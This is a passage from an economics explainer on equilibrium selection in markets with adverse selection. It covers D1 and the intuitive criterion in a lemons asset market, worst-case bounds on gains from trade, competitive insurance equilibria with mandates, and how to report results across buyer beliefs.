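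In one equilibrium, only low assets trade, at a price of 1. The buyer would refuse any higher price because he would take it as a sign of a low asset. The total gain is 0.02.

In a separating equilibrium, owners of low assets charge 1 and always sell, while owners of high assets charge 2. The buyer is indifferent at both prices and accepts the price of 2 with probability one sixth. A higher probability would lead owners of low assets to charge 2 too, since a sale at that price earns them 1.2 instead of 0.2. The total gain is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.4/6 = 0.08.

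In a pooling equilibrium, everyone charges 1.90 and the buyer accepts.

| Outcome | Low owner's gain | High owner's gain | Total gain | Intuitive criterion | D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only low assets trade | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | Permits | Rejects |
| Separation | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Permits | Permits |
| Pooling at 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.38 | Permits | Rejects |

The intuitive criterion rules out none of these, because the owner of a low asset would gain from selling at any unused price at which the other owner might want to sell.

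D1 compares how likely a sale must be for each owner to try an off-path price. If only low assets trade, the owner of a high asset currently earns nothing and would try 1.90 for any chance of a sale, while the owner of a low asset needs a chance above 18%. The buyer must therefore take 1.90 as a sign of a high asset and accept, which breaks the equilibrium. In the pooling equilibrium, the owner of a high asset would try 1.95 if the chance of a sale exceeds 86%, compared with 96% for the owner of a low one. The buyer must accept 1.95 too, so this equilibrium also fails. Under separation, the owner of a low asset would try any price between 1 and 2 at a lower chance of a sale than the owner of a high one, so D1 requires the worst belief and the equilibrium survives.

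The outcome that survives D1 thus achieves about a fifth of the possible gains. Both owners prefer pooling and the buyer breaks even either way, so a test that compares equilibria would favour it. The passive belief also leads to pooling at 1.90, since the buyer would accept any lower price.

The comparative statics are also odd. Under separation, the total gain is 0.2 − 0.133λ, so it falls as the share of good assets, λ, rises. It approaches 0.067 as low assets disappear, then jumps to 0.4 when none are left. Under pooling, which requires λ ≥ 0.6, the gain rises smoothly with λ.

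Good assets do trade in the separating equilibrium. *Price Signals Quality* (Ellingsen, 1995) showed that, contrary to a widespread belief, high quality can sell with positive probability even when buyers have no information of their own. *A Scent of Lemon* gives the buyer a noisy signal of quality and finds that high-quality goods still sell with positive probability as the signal becomes uninformative, although the predictions are discontinuous at the limits of no information and full information.

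### The least that trade can achieve

In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) study how bad an equilibrium can be when the modeller places no restriction on how buyers interpret unexpected prices. They do this by working out what a seller can guarantee herself without knowing how the buyer will interpret her price. However suspicious the buyer is, he will value the asset at least as much as he would if he knew that she had received the worst possible news about it. A seller who has received that news can therefore earn at least what she would earn if the buyer knew it.

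In the example above, the owner of a low asset can always sell at just under 1 and gain almost 0.2. A tenth of all assets are low, so the expected gain is at least 0.02 in every equilibrium. It is exactly 0.02 in the equilibrium where only low assets trade, so the bound can't be improved.

Durvasula and Roughgarden's model is richer. Buyers and sellers also differ in how much they care about quality, so some worthwhile trades fail even when both know the quality. If the worst news has probability at least π, and tastes and quality have suitably regular distributions, every sequential equilibrium achieves at least

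π² / (4e)

of the maximum gains from trade, where e is about 2.718. This is about 2.3% when π is one half and 0.09% when π is a tenth. The probability enters twice because the guaranteed trades happen only after bad news, and the assets involved are then worth less. If the buyer has information too, the bound also depends on how likely his most optimistic signal is.

Durvasula and Roughgarden give an example in which gains from trade are this sensitive to rare bad news. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the seller learns only whether it is below some threshold t. In one equilibrium, the buyer takes every price as a sign of low quality, so only sellers with bad news trade. The gains are then 0.75t² of the maximum, which is about 19% when t is one half but less than 1% when t is a tenth. The same market has other equilibria in which the gains don't vanish as t shrinks.

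### Policies that nobody buys

In an insurance market, the corresponding question is who would buy a policy that nobody buys now. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017), in *Perfect Competition in Markets with Adverse Selection*, start from a *weak equilibrium*, where customers choose the best policy at current prices and each policy that sells is priced at its average cost. Policies that don't sell can have any price that keeps customers from buying them. A weak equilibrium can therefore leave everyone uninsured because every policy is too expensive, or give everyone full insurance because partial cover is too expensive.

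Some of these outcomes require more than pessimism about customers. Suppose a policy would cost $500 a year to provide to the riskiest customers. An insurer who expected only them to buy it could still charge slightly more than $500, and risk-averse customers would pay. No belief about customers justifies pricing the policy at $2,000, so a market where no insurance is sold because of that price resembles the Nash equilibrium in which employers threaten a wage of zero.

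Azevedo and Gottlieb ask what would happen if the price of an unsold policy fell until someone wanted it. In their example, nobody buys a policy at $1,100, but customers would start to buy it below $1,000. If those customers would each cost an insurer $1,500, it makes sense that no insurer offers the policy. If they would each cost $500, an insurer could enter and make a profit, so the market isn't in equilibrium.

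To make this precise, they add a few imaginary customers who buy every policy and never make a claim, so that every policy has buyers and a well-defined average cost. Although these customers make policies that no real customer buys look cheap to provide, the result is close to what D1 gives. A low price attracts real customers, whose claims push the price up until some real customer is indifferent to buying. In the standard model with two levels of risk, the only equilibrium left is least-cost separation: high-risk customers buy full insurance, and low-risk customers buy just little enough that high-risk customers don't prefer their policy.

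This outcome also jumps when the last high-risk customer disappears. Azevedo and Gottlieb attribute this problem partly to the assumption that customers come in only two types and differ in only one respect. They find that when customers differ in richer ways, small changes in the market generally have small effects on the set of equilibria.

Their theory also predicts the effects of mandates, which ban low coverage much as a government might ban low levels of a signal. In a health insurance model based on estimates from real data, they require everyone to have at least 60% coverage. People with less coverage move up to 60%. Because these newcomers are cheap to insure, the price of the 60% policy falls, and some people with more generous policies switch down to it. A simple forecast that changed only the coverage of people below 60% would miss this switching. About 85% of customers end up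 with the minimum, but the mandate still raises consumer surplus considerably. A weak equilibrium couldn't give these predictions, because it would allow almost any price for the policies people might switch to.

### Reporting results across beliefs

A modeller can start by reporting the range of outcomes under the worst belief, because this range includes every outcome that any other belief can support. *Lemonade from lemons* (2026) similarly maps the payoffs that buyer and seller can get as their information varies, in a market where the seller posts a price. Durvasula and Roughgarden report only the bottom of the range, which is enough for a guarantee.

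In the education game with λ = 0.4, a ban never lowers surplus or hurts the low type, whichever equilibrium it replaces. Its effect on the high type ranges from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.4, so saying whether she gains or loses requires a selection rule.

Surplus can fall after a policy is introduced even if the range of possible surpluses improves, because beliefs might change along with the policy. The rebated tax of 1 raises the lowest possible surplus from 1.00 to 1.24 and leaves the highest at 1.40. But if workers pooled at zero before the tax and at 0.2 units after it, surplus would fall from 1.40 to 1.24. The modeller therefore has to say whether she holds the selection rule fixed.

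She should also state the rule in full, including how it breaks ties. Vaccari, for instance, uses D1, adds a rule that favours senders where D1 leaves more than one outcome, and puts robustness results in a supplement. Camboni and colleagues explain which equilibria would return if they dropped their belief restriction.

Finally, she can report how far beliefs may move before a result fails. In the asset market, pooling at 1.90 survives an offer of 1.95 as long as the buyer thinks the asset has at most a 95% chance of being the better kind. Separation fails if he thinks an asset priced at 1.10 has more than a 10% chance of being the better kind. Readers who know the market can then judge which belief is more plausible.
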